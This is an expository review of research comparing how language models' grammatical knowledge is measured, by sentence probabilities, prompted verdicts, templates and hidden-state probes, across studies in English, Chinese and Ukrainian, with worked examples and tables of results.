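A researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The researcher can also quote the words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered the question perfectly would give "is" and "are" the same probabilities both times. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy tested whether six models do so. The models were three sizes of Flan-T5, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and OpenAI's text-curie-001, davinci2 and davinci3.

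They set four tasks, listed here from the closest to plain word prediction to the most distant.

| Task | Probabilities measured | Question asked |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | What comes next? |
| Word comparison | "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the" | Which of the two words is likelier? |
| Sentence judgement | "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" | Is this one a good sentence? (asked of each) |
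| Sentence comparison | The same two sentences | Which one is better? |

Hu and Levy also wrote three prompts for each task. For word prediction, the simplest prompt put a short question first and the unfinished sentence last, so the model only had to continue the text. Another phrased the question as an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant". The most complex prompt quoted the unfinished sentence, then asked the question and ended with "Answer:".

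For the three comparison and judgement tasks, they calculated how strongly each method favoured the right option on every item, as a difference in log probability, and correlated the two sets of differences. For word prediction, they correlated the log probabilities of the right word. The correlations generally weakened as the task or the prompt moved away from predicting the next word. The strong correlations for tasks and prompts close to next-word prediction are less impressive than they look, because a model that ignored the simplest question and merely continued the sentence would also agree with its own probabilities.

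The probabilities were nearly always at least as accurate as the answers. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar correctly doesn't prove that it lacks the grammar. Models that beat chance did better when they saw both sentences than when they judged one at a time. A bias toward answering "yes" may explain part of this gain.

Two details limit the result. For the Flan-T5 models, half of those tested, Hu and Levy had only a substitute for sentence probability. Flan-T5 does not produce ordinary left-to-right sentence probabilities, so they hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities of the hidden words. Also, in a preliminary test on Chinese sentence pairs, davinci3 was right about 60% of the time when scored by its probabilities and 80% of the time when asked. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may need some Chinese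 text before it can assess a Chinese sentence.

### Model size

Hu and Frank's results from 13 base models fit their idea that asking a model questions understates the ability of small models more than that of large ones. The evidence for grammar is weak, though, because the interaction between model size and test method was barely significant (p = 0.046) and only one model had more than 13 billion parameters.

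Pythia and OLMo were the two model families that stayed near chance on the prompted question. Hu and Frank suspect that Pythia had too little training text, about a tenth as much as Llama 2. This can't explain OLMo's result, because OLMo had slightly more than Llama 2. Hu and Frank also tracked OLMo through its training on a word-prediction task. Its directly measured predictions stopped improving early, while its answers to the question "What word is most likely to come next?" kept improving for longer. They could not repeat this comparison for grammar, because even the fully trained OLMo answered too poorly.

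Song's team extended the range of model sizes to 405 billion parameters, testing 21 base and instruction-tuned models with eight prompts. Sentence probabilities were more accurate than the models' answers when asked for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but less accurate for models with 70 billion or more.

Instruction tuning separated usable models from the rest better than size did in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026), which tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences. All the models were small enough to run on one or two ordinary graphics cards. The researchers asked each model which sentence, A or B, followed the standard language, then swapped the sentences and asked again. Ten models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs, almost always sticking to one letter instead.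 One of these ten had 12 billion parameters, while an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion chose the same sentence about two thirds of the time.

Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that, for models that always answer with the same letter, accuracy on the question measures only how strongly they prefer that letter. Their scoring rule doesn't support this, because it averages the model's preference over both orders of the sentences, so a constant preference for one letter cancels out. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 when the right sentence is A and 0.7 when the right sentence is B. It answers "A" both times, but the rule counts the pair as correct because "A" was more likely when it was the right answer. This may be how one model achieved the third-highest accuracy while choosing the same sentence in both orders for fewer than one pair in five.

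Averaged over the 19 models, probabilities were more accurate than answers on five of the six kinds of sentence. On subject-verb agreement, for example, accuracy was 95.1% for probabilities and 83.8% for answers. The exception was the vocative, the form of a name used in Ukrainian to address someone. The models usually assigned a higher probability to plain "Oleh" than to the standard "Olezhe", so their probabilities were right only 15.3% of the time. Their answers were right 32.5% of the time, still far below chance.

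### Nine methods in English and Chinese

Ide and colleagues suspected that the choice between probabilities and questions was too narrow, so they compared nine methods. Three used sentence probability, either raw or corrected for length in one of two ways. Four placed the sentences in a template. For the other two, they asked the model either which of two sentences was acceptable or whether a single sentence was.

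The basic template consists of a statement such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable", followed by the sentence. The researcher computes the log probability of the whole text, which has two parts:

log P(template, s) = log P(template) + log P(s | template)

The first part is the same for both sentences of a pair, so it cancels when they are compared. This leaves the probability of each sentence after a statement that it is acceptable. The model isn't asked for an answer, so this is still a measure of sentence probability, but the statement makes grammatical text a more relevant continuation.

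The table shows accuracy on BLiMP, in per cent, for four of the methods.

| Model | Raw probability | Template | A or B | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 79.6 | 84.4 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 88.9 |
| Mixtral, base | 82.5 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| Mixtral, instruction-tuned | 82.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2, base | 80.4 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
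| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 86.8 |

The template was more accurate than raw probability for every model. In all three families, instruction tuning slightly lowered accuracy measured by raw probability and raised it for the choice between A and B. Yes/no scores rose 15 points for Llama 3, stayed level for Mixtral and fell two points for Qwen2.

On a similar test set for Chinese, the template was the best method for all six models. Yes/no scoring was worse than raw probability for five of them, by up to 8.6 points, so the advantage of asking does not necessarily hold in another language.

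For most models, yes/no scoring was better on subject-verb agreement and binding, and the template was better on ellipsis and quantifiers. Since the answers were better on some phenomena, they are not just a less reliable version of the probabilities. When Ide's team combined the two methods by majority vote, Qwen2 reached 90.2% on BLiMP, higher than with either method alone.

Both methods were less accurate on pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Average accuracy was 71.6% on these pairs and 87.9% on the others. People's accuracy fell much less, from 89.7% to 83.1%. Because the weakness appears with both methods, it more likely comes from what the models have learned than from how the researchers tested them.

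### What instruction tuning changes

An early study of meaning suggested that instruction tuning can reverse which method is more accurate, comparing probabilities or asking the model to choose. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) used pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The base version of Mistral 7B gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability 82% of the time, but chose it only 63% of the time when asked to pick one. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 73% and 84%. But Falcon and MPT, two models of the same size, stayed at chance on every prompt even after tuning.

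Tuning can also make probabilities a worse guide to grammar. *UrBLiMP* (2025) reports that the base versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters were significantly more accurate in Urdu than the tuned versions. The largest known drop in accuracy is in *FreqBLiMP*, for which White and Arase tested ten models on new versions of the BLiMP pairs. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the three large models they tested both before and after tuning.

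| Model | Raw probability | Template | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9 | 66.2 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4 | 81.1 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6 | 79.5 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2 | 78.0 | 87.2 |

A researcher who relied on sentence probability would conclude that the tuned Gemma 4 knows little English grammar, even though it has the highest yes/no score. White and Arase write that tuning consistently lowers accuracy as measured by sentence probability, but their figures for Llama 3.1 show a small rise. Qwen2.5's accuracy falls only slightly, so the large drop may be specific to Gemma 4 or to the way its developers tuned it.

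The smallest model, a base version of Gemma 4 called E4B, had the opposite problem, scoring 77.3% by probability but only 52.9% on yes/no, which is close to chance. Not all small base models fail this way. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion both did better on yes/no than by probability, though they are much smaller than the 70 billion at which Song's team found the switch. Yes/no was also the weaker method for base Llama 3 in Ide's test but the stronger one for base Llama 3.1 in White and Arase's.

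White and Arase think that a tuned model's probabilities partly reflect its training for conversation. "These casseroles disgust Kayla", with nothing before it, is neither a helpful reply nor part of a chat, so its probability may depend on how well it suits a chatbot's style. The yes/no question, however, came in the chat format the model was trained on.

The size of the probability differences fits this explanation. On the pairs with the rarest words, the base and tuned versions of Gemma 4 favoured the grammatical sentence by nearly the same average margin, 2.62 and 2.58 in log probability. Yet the base version was right on 76.0% of the pairs and the tuned version on 58.3%. The tuned model's margins must therefore be distributed very differently, probably varying much more in both directions. Tuning seems to have added large differences unrelated to grammar without erasing the preference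 for grammatical sentences.

### Stress placement and the difference between input and output

A model can also assign a sentence a low probability because of its typography. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, studied stress, which writers can mark with capitals. "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Both sentences are grammatical, so the comparison tests whether a sentence fits its context.

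Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, marked the stress in eight common ways, including capitals, bold and italics, and tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. To measure probabilities, Pasternak presented each sentence as a chatbot's reply or the continuation of one, which avoids the problem of using a bare sentence outside any chat.

Sentence probabilities were more accurate than chance for every model and were the most accurate method for the smaller ones. Among the larger models, Gemma 4 31B answered forced-choice questions correctly 95.3% of the time with one prompt and 91.7% with another, both far above the accuracy of its probabilities. But forced choice was significantly more accurate than probabilities in only five of the 34 combinations of model and prompt. Yes/no questions were generally less accurate than forced choices.

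Pasternak attributes the success of the forced choice to the sentences being input rather than output. Chatbots rarely put a word in capitals or bold without a reason in the conversation, so both sentences are improbable as output, and this can obscure the smaller effect of where the stress falls. In a forced choice, the model only has to write "A" or "B", and it can also compare the two sentences directly.

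If this is right, an even stranger way of marking stress should lower accuracy more for probabilities than for forced choices. Pasternak tested this by surrounding the stressed word with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$". Accuracy generally fell, but it fell more for probabilities, even after Pasternak allowed for the two methods' different starting levels. The forced choice was significantly better in twelve combinations, up from five. Probabilities still beat chance for all 17 models, which shows that the models could apply what they had learned about stress to markers they had never seen.

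The yes/no results complicate the explanation, because the sentence is also input in a yes/no question, yet accuracy with the random symbols was close to chance. As Pasternak acknowledges, seeing both sentences together may matter more than whether they are input. Alternatively, the yes/no prompts may have been poor. The task may also contribute, because "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is good English, and "yes" is a reasonable answer unless the better version appears beside it.

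### Rare words

Rare words offer another test of the explanation, since they too make both sentences of a pair improbable. White and Arase generated their pairs using words from three levels of frequency. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of text, and the rarest occur once every 6 million to 60 million words. Every base model assigned much lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words.

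Accuracy hardly changed, because the penalty applied to both sentences. It fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points from the common to the rarest words when the team compared sentence probabilities. For the six base models that could handle the yes/no question, it fell by 1.5 points when measured by probability and 2.8 points when measured by yes/no answers. Putting an improbable sentence in the input instead of the output did not protect accuracy here. A model may need to know a rare word to judge the grammar, whereas it can ignore what random symbols are.

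The largest losses occurred in constructions that depend on facts about a particular verb or noun. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "readjust" can take an object and "flounce" normally can't. Agreement, which is visible in word endings, remained stable or improved. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" may lead a model to favour the wrong verb. Replacing "sergeants" with a rare plural reduces this effect.

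Rare words can lower yes/no accuracy much more than accuracy by probability, or the reverse. On pairs that test whether a verb can appear without its object, yes/no accuracy fell from 87.0% to 72.6%, while accuracy by probability fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%. On one type of ellipsis, the base Gemma 4 31B's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 37.5% by probability but stayed at about 92% on yes/no.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the sentences themselves. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 of the 67 types. On the types where models had got worse, the speakers could not decide on 15.6% of the pairs with common words and 32.5% of those with the rarest. On the pairs they did decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7%. The models' yes/no accuracy on the same types dropped by 6.7 points, or by 4.2 points when White and Arase kept only the pairs where at least two speakers had chosen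 the intended sentence.

### How yes/no scores differ from the answers a user sees

The yes/no scores of Ide's team, White and Arase, and Pasternak all compare two sentences, so they are not the accuracy of single answers. Pasternak's formula looks different from the others, since it adds up the log probabilities of the right answers to both sentences and checks whether the sum exceeds that of the wrong answers. Rearranging it gives:

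log [P(yes | good) / P(no | good)] > log [P(yes | bad) / P(no | bad)]

The ratio of "yes" to "no" rises whenever the share of "yes" rises, so this is the same test as comparing the two "yes" shares.

White and Arase's figures allow an estimate of the difference for a user. They report how much larger the "yes" share was, on average, for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one. If the software draws "yes" or "no" at a temperature of 1, the expected accuracy on single sentences is 0.5 plus half of that average gap. The table applies this formula to the pairs with common words.

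| Model | Pairs correct | Average difference in "yes" share | Expected accuracy of drawn answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 80.7% | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 81.9% | 0.08 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 86.6% | 0.12 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 87.6% | 0.19 | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 87.2% | 0.33 | 66.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 89.0% | 0.41 | 70.5% |

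The base version of Llama 3.1 8B ranks four in five pairs correctly, but its answers about single sentences would be little better than chance. Tuning raised Gemma 4's pair score by 7 points and the expected accuracy of its answers by more than 16 points. At a temperature of zero, accuracy would instead depend on how often the "yes" share is above one half for the grammatical sentence and below one half for the ungrammatical one, which can't be determined from an average difference.

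## Is sentence probability a fair measure of what a model knows about grammar?

Sentence probability is a fair measure when the two sentences being compared mean the same thing and differ only in grammar. The probability of a single sentence is a poor measure of grammar, because it also depends on the sentence's length, its words and how likely anyone is to express that meaning. Researchers have therefore begun to look for grammaticality in models' internal states. They have found signs of it, but have not shown that models use this information.

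### What else affects a sentence's probability

Chomsky's best-known example of the difference between probability and grammaticality is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although nobody was likely to say it. The same words in reverse order are also unlikely to turn up in conversation, but are ungrammatical. The pair is a weaker example than it seems, because the three-word sequences in the reversed string are jointly about 38 times less probable than those in the original, as Sprouse and other colleagues report in a later article. Even a crude statistical model therefore gives the grammatical string a higher probability. Probability and grammaticality still differ, because length and word frequency strongly affect models' probabilities but have little effect on people's judgements, as Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues note in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*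 (2025).

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that language models do not distinguish between what is likely and what is grammatical. He gave ChatGPT the beginning "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. ChatGPT chose "are", which is common but ungrammatical after "duck", over "destroys", which is grammatical but odd. Li and Kim (2026) point out in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* that this was a metalinguistic query. The answer therefore shows that ChatGPT judged wrongly, but not what probabilities it assigned to the two words.

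Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested the objection directly in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences and four altered versions of each, then measured the surprisal of all of them in eight models.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | John was craving a glass of cold water. |
| Less frequent phrase | John was craving a glass of cold beer. |
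| Ungrammatical | John was craving a glass of water cold. |
| Odd in practice | John was craving a glass of cold tears. |
| Odd in meaning | John was craving a glass of cold laptops. |

The ungrammatical version did not stand out as it should have if surprisal were a specific sign of bad grammar. Its surprisal was much higher than that of the version with the less frequent phrase in every model. But in seven of the eight models it did not differ significantly from that of the version about tears, and in the eighth the version about tears had higher surprisal. The version about laptops had the highest surprisal in all eight. Leivada and colleagues compare the usual method to inferring from a diner's grimace that a dish has too much salt. The inference works if the only bad dishes on the table are salty ones, but too much oregano would cause the same grimace.

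The experiment shows that a sentence's low probability does not identify what is wrong with it. It is weaker evidence against comparing matched pairs, because replacing "water" with "laptops" changes what John wants, while reversing "cold water" to "water cold" does not. The case for matched pairs doesn't depend on bad grammar lowering probability more than nonsense does. The experiment also tested only one kind of grammatical error, reversing the last two words.

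### The search for a cut-off

In 2024, Leivada, Dentella and Günther had framed the objection differently, as a demand for a single surprisal cut-off between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They found none for the two davinci models, then repeated the search with Hu and Frank's probabilities from 13 base models, for the original 80 sentences with their counterparts and for BLiMP. Even the best cut-off for each model sorted only 55% to 61% of the sentences correctly. These figures are generous, because the researchers chose each cut-off after seeing which sentences were grammatical.

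The same models did much better on pairs. An invented example with two pairs shows how both results can be true at once.

| Pair | Log probability of the grammatical sentence | Log probability of the ungrammatical sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, everyday sentences | −20 | −27 | 7 |
| Long, unusual sentences | −45 | −52 | 7 |

In each pair the grammatical sentence is about 1,100 times (e⁷) as probable as the other, so the model ranks both pairs correctly. But if a researcher accepts every sentence above a single cut-off, no cut-off sorts more than three of the four sentences correctly, because the ungrammatical everyday sentence is more probable than the grammatical unusual one. A cut-off of −25 accepts the grammatical everyday sentence but wrongly rejects the grammatical unusual one. A cut-off of −50 accepts both grammatical sentences, but also the ungrammatical one at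 −27. A cut-off of −35 leads to both mistakes.

No model could pass the cut-off test perfectly using raw probability, because the probabilities of all possible strings add up to at most one. If a model gives some ungrammatical string a probability of one in a million, at most a million strings can be as probable or more so. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, so all but a finite number of them must be less probable than that string. Hu and colleagues make this argument in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, their reply to the cut-off analysis, and add a theory of how much overlap to expect between the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical strings.

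### Messages and their wording

The theory starts from how text comes about. A writer has a message m and puts it into words, either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then a sum over all the messages and both ways of wording them:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Hu and colleagues make several simplifying assumptions. Each message has exactly one grammatical wording, which they ensure by treating "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as two messages. Errors are rare, and the probability of making one, ε, is roughly the same for every message. A faulty wording is usually close to the correct one. If there are K possible single errors, each has a probability of about ε/K.

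A grammatical sentence can arise as the correct wording of its own message or as a slip in wording another message. The second route adds little unless a far more common message is only a slip away, so:

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m)

An ungrammatical sentence can arise only through an error. If it is one error away from the correct wording, then:

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log(ε/K)

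Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the message term and leaves log(K/ε). This is positive however unlikely the message is, so a model that has learned the distribution of text should favour the grammatical sentence in every matched pair. If 1% of messages contain errors and there are 11 possible errors, the difference is log 1,100, or about 7, as in the table.

When the sentences come from different pairs, the messages no longer cancel:

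log P(grammatical) − log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m₁) − log P(m₂) + log(K/ε)

The two messages in the table differ by 25, which outweighs an advantage of 7. Suppose that a model favours the grammatical sentence by exactly 7 in every pair, and that the log probabilities of the messages form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. The model ranks every pair correctly, yet the best possible cut-off sorts only about 59% of the single sentences correctly. The accuracy of 55% to 61% could therefore come from a model that always prefers grammatical wording or from one that does so inconsistently, and the cut-off test can't distinguish between them.

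A model's preference for likely messages can also mislead researchers who compare sentences that look well matched. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", although only the second is grammatical. Hu and colleagues explain that people mostly talk about one moon. The two strings differ by one letter, but a reader would probably take "The moon emerge" as a slip for "The moon emerges", which has a different meaning from "The moons emerge". Some standard test pairs have the same weakness. "The cats annoys Tim" could be a slip for "The cats annoy Tim" or for "The cat annoys Tim", and in the second case the pair isn't matched for meaning.

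The assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful for some constructions. Hu and colleagues mention that people may be more likely to make a grammatical error when a message requires three levels of centre embedding. If writers usually leave out a verb in such sentences, the ungrammatical version may be more common, and a model that has accurately learned how people write would assign it a higher probability. Probability would then be a poor guide to the rule, even within a matched pair.

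### Tests of the theory

Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used two base models for each language. The English models were GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

The theory predicts that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair will be correlated, because the sentences share a message. They were, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences' meanings moved apart, which the team measured with a separate model that represents each sentence as a list of numbers. This is a weak test, because the sentences in a pair also share their length and most of their words, so almost any theory would predict a correlation.

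It also predicts that sentence pairs with larger differences in log probability will have larger differences in people's ratings. Ratings of English sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* and Chinese sentences from a syntax textbook fit this prediction. The team first discarded the quarter of the pairs whose sentences differed most in form, such as an English pair that matched a sentence about falling apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Among the remaining English pairs, the correlation was weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning, as predicted, but the Chinese pairs did not clearly show this. The team suggests that the Chinese pairs varied less in how much their meanings differed, or that the model measuring this difference was poor.

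The last prediction is that the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences will overlap when the sentences are unpaired. The team measured the overlap with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. In the invented example the AUC is 0.75, because the grammatical sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairings. In the real data it never exceeded 0.75, while the same models ranked about 80% of the minimal pairs correctly.

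That ceiling held even after the team corrected the probabilities for length and word frequency. A common correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = (log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)) / |s|

Here Pᵤ(s) is the probability the sentence would have if its words were drawn at random according to their frequency, and |s| is its length. Suppose a five-word sentence has a log probability of −30 and a log Pᵤ(s) of −45. Its score is (−30 + 45)/5 = 3. A ten-word sentence with values of −58 and −88 also scores (−58 + 88)/10 = 3, although its raw log probability is 28 lower. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that an earlier study needed such corrections to get reasonable correlations between human ratings and model probabilities, and found SLOR the most robust. In tests by Hu and colleagues, SLOR and the average log probability per token separated the sentences best, but neither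 removes the effect of an unlikely message.

Models almost always write grammatical text, even though the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical strings overlap. This only requires ungrammatical strings to have a small total probability, so some of them can still be more probable than some grammatical sentences.

The reply answers the demand for a cut-off, because overlap isn't evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. It doesn't prove that models have that knowledge. Evidence for that has to come from the results on pairs of sentences, and the researcher must know beforehand that the two sentences in each pair match in meaning. The theory also applies only to the extent that a model has learned the distribution of ordinary text, so it suits base models better than instruction-tuned ones, whose probabilities further training may have distorted.

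### Grammaticality in a model's internal states

A language model represents each token in a sentence internally as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. It computes the probabilities of the next token from these hidden states, but the hidden states may contain information that the probabilities don't reveal. To look for this information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of a sentence from its hidden states. A probe can judge a sentence on its own, without comparing it with a counterpart.

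Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes without any sentences from linguists. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, producing strings such as "you reading Spencer Have been?". The probes learned to tell originals from damaged copies using the hidden state at the end of the sentence. The team then tested the probes on the subtler errors in BLiMP, in six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

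On single BLiMP sentences, the probes had an AUC of about 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for average log probability. On pairs, the probes were right 80% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% to 79% for probability. The difference varied by grammatical phenomenon. In the largest model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the probe ranked 91% of the negative polarity pairs correctly and probability 71%, but probability did better on ellipsis, with 82% to the probe's 74%.

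But probability did better than the probes when both sentences were grammatical and one was merely less plausible, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probes' scores also correlated only weakly or moderately with log probability, at 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and test. Wang and colleagues conclude that models acquire, to some extent, a distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that differs from likelihood. This is evidence against Katzir's claim that models have no such distinction, though an AUC below 0.8 means that the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences still overlap considerably.

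### A simpler probe in 25 models

A flexible classifier might find a pattern that plays no important part in the model. Li and Kim therefore used one of the simplest probes available, the mass-mean probe. They averaged the hidden states of the grammatical sentences to get μ₁ and those of the ungrammatical sentences to get μ₀. The difference between the averages is a direction in the space of hidden states:

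θ = μ₁ − μ₀

For a new sentence with hidden state x, the probe computes:

g(x) = σ(θᵀx)

The product θᵀx multiplies the matching numbers in θ and x and adds the results, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. Li and Kim first centred the hidden states by subtracting their mean, so a positive total means "grammatical". Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. If the averages were (2, 1) for grammatical sentences and (−2, −1) for ungrammatical ones, θ would be (4, 2). A new sentence at (1, −1) would get 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe would classify it as grammatical.

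Li and Kim tested 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They fitted each probe to 1,600 sentences from linguistics articles and a textbook, then applied it to the 67 BLiMP sets. The probe succeeded on 9 sets (13.4%) for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 63 (94.0%) for Qwen3-14B. Probes tended to succeed on more sets in larger models.

A probe counted as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points, so as little as about 55% correct could be enough. In a later experiment on five of the strongest models, successful probes averaged 66.6% on English sentences. On pairs, the probes ranged from 13.4 points less accurate than probability to 6.9 points more accurate, and the larger models did best. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Li and Kim did not look for the layer of each model where the signal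 was strongest, so their figures may understate what the hidden states contain.

The signal appears only once the sentence contains an error. "These dogs likes to jump" is fine until "likes". Probes fitted to the hidden state just before the critical word did not distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but probes fitted at that word or at the end of the sentence did.

### Controls for probability, plausibility and truth

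The probes might have been detecting some other property that usually accompanies good grammar, such as high probability. To rule out probability, Li and Kim fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would learn to associate low probability with good grammar, and would then fail on new sentences. The probes' average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

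They next applied the grammar probes to 26 sets of sentences that differed in plausibility, factual truth or qualities such as how easily a reader can picture the scene. The probes succeeded in 11.2% of cases on average, compared with 55.9% when probes fitted to one grammatical phenomenon were tested on another. Probes fitted to the other properties succeeded on grammar in 11.5% of cases, so there is some overlap, but it is limited. Grammar probes fitted to plausible sentences worked almost as well on implausible ones, losing about one point on average.

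To remove the overlap, Li and Kim computed a direction φ for the other properties in the same way as θ and subtracted the part of θ that lies along it:

θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

The altered probes performed much like the original ones. When φ instead came from grammar probes for other sets of sentences, the altered probes could no longer detect grammaticality. This shows that subtracting the right direction can destroy a signal. It also suggests that different kinds of grammatical error share a direction, which unrelated tricks for individual constructions would not explain.

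Transfer between phenomena supports the same conclusion. Li and Kim fitted probes to each of 40 BLiMP sets and tested them on all 40. Excluding tests within the same phenomenon lowered the success rate at the end of the sentence by only 2.2 percentage points on average. Accuracy was still 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, so part of what the probes detect is specific to particular constructions.

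Probes fitted to English also worked to some degree on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. In two Llama models they did nearly as well as probes fitted to the language itself, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B their success rate dropped sharply. Wang and colleagues found that English probes usually separated single sentences by grammaticality better than probability did in six other languages. On Dutch pairs, however, probability was more accurate than the probes in all four models they tested.

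### Whether a model uses what a probe finds

A probe shows that a researcher can extract a distinction from a model's hidden states, but the model may never use that distinction when it predicts a word or answers a question. To show that it does, a researcher would have to shift the hidden state along θ, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the model's probabilities or verdicts change as predicted. Li and Kim did not do this, and they state that the mechanism that places a sentence on one side of the boundary is unknown.

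Information that a probe can read from a model may have little bearing on the model's performance. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) fitted three kinds of probe to 32 models to recover sentence structure, such as which word depends on which. How well the probes recovered the structure did not predict how well the models did on BLiMP. This result doesn't carry over directly to probes for grammaticality, since these probes targeted structure.

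## Does a verdict report the model's own grammar?

Nobody has yet shown that a model's verdicts reveal the grammar it uses when it writes. Song and colleagues looked for such a link in 21 models. The models' answers about grammar were informative, but a model's answers predicted its own sentence probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. The result does not rule out a weak link, and it covers only models whose probabilities outsiders can read.

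### Two sources of a correct verdict

A model can learn in two ways that "The cats annoys Tim" is wrong. Training on ordinary text makes "annoy" more likely than "annoys" after "The cats", and the model may use that learning when asked about the sentence. But the training text also includes grammar books, style guides and linguistics papers, so the model may instead apply a rule stated in them. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) makes a similar distinction for people. Native speakers have tacit knowledge of their language even if they can't put it into words, while metalinguistic knowledge is explicit knowledge about the language. A student of Latin may know from a textbook which ending a noun needs and still be unable to hold a conversation.

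A model's own usage and the advice in style guides usually lead to the same verdict, but they can conflict. Suppose a model almost always writes "Who did you give the book to?" but rejects the sentence when asked to judge it, as a strict style guide would. The verdict then reflects the style guides, and a linguist would be wrong to treat it as a report of the model's own grammar.

A verdict is a self-report only if the model can introspect, which here means having access to information about its own internal state that a near-identical model would not provide. Grammar is convenient for testing this because researchers can check the model's reports against the probabilities it assigns to sentences.

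### Two scores for each pair

For each of their 1,048 minimal pairs, Song and colleagues computed two scores. The first, called D here for "direct", is the difference in log probability between the sentences:

D = log P(good sentence) − log P(bad sentence)

The second, V for "verdict", measures how strongly the model favours the good sentence when asked. The model has to answer "1" or "2", and the researchers ask twice, with the sentences in both orders, so that a preference for one number cancels out:

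V = ½ [log P("1" | good first) − log P("2" | good first) + log P("2" | good second) − log P("1" | good second)]

For example, a model might give "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" a log probability of −32 and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are" a log probability of −35, so D is 3. When the good sentence comes first, the model might give "1" a probability of 0.7 and "2" a probability of 0.2. When it comes second, the model might give "2" a probability of 0.5 and "1" a probability of 0.4. V is then half the sum of log(0.7/0.2) and log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.74. Both scores are positive, so the two methods agree on this pair.

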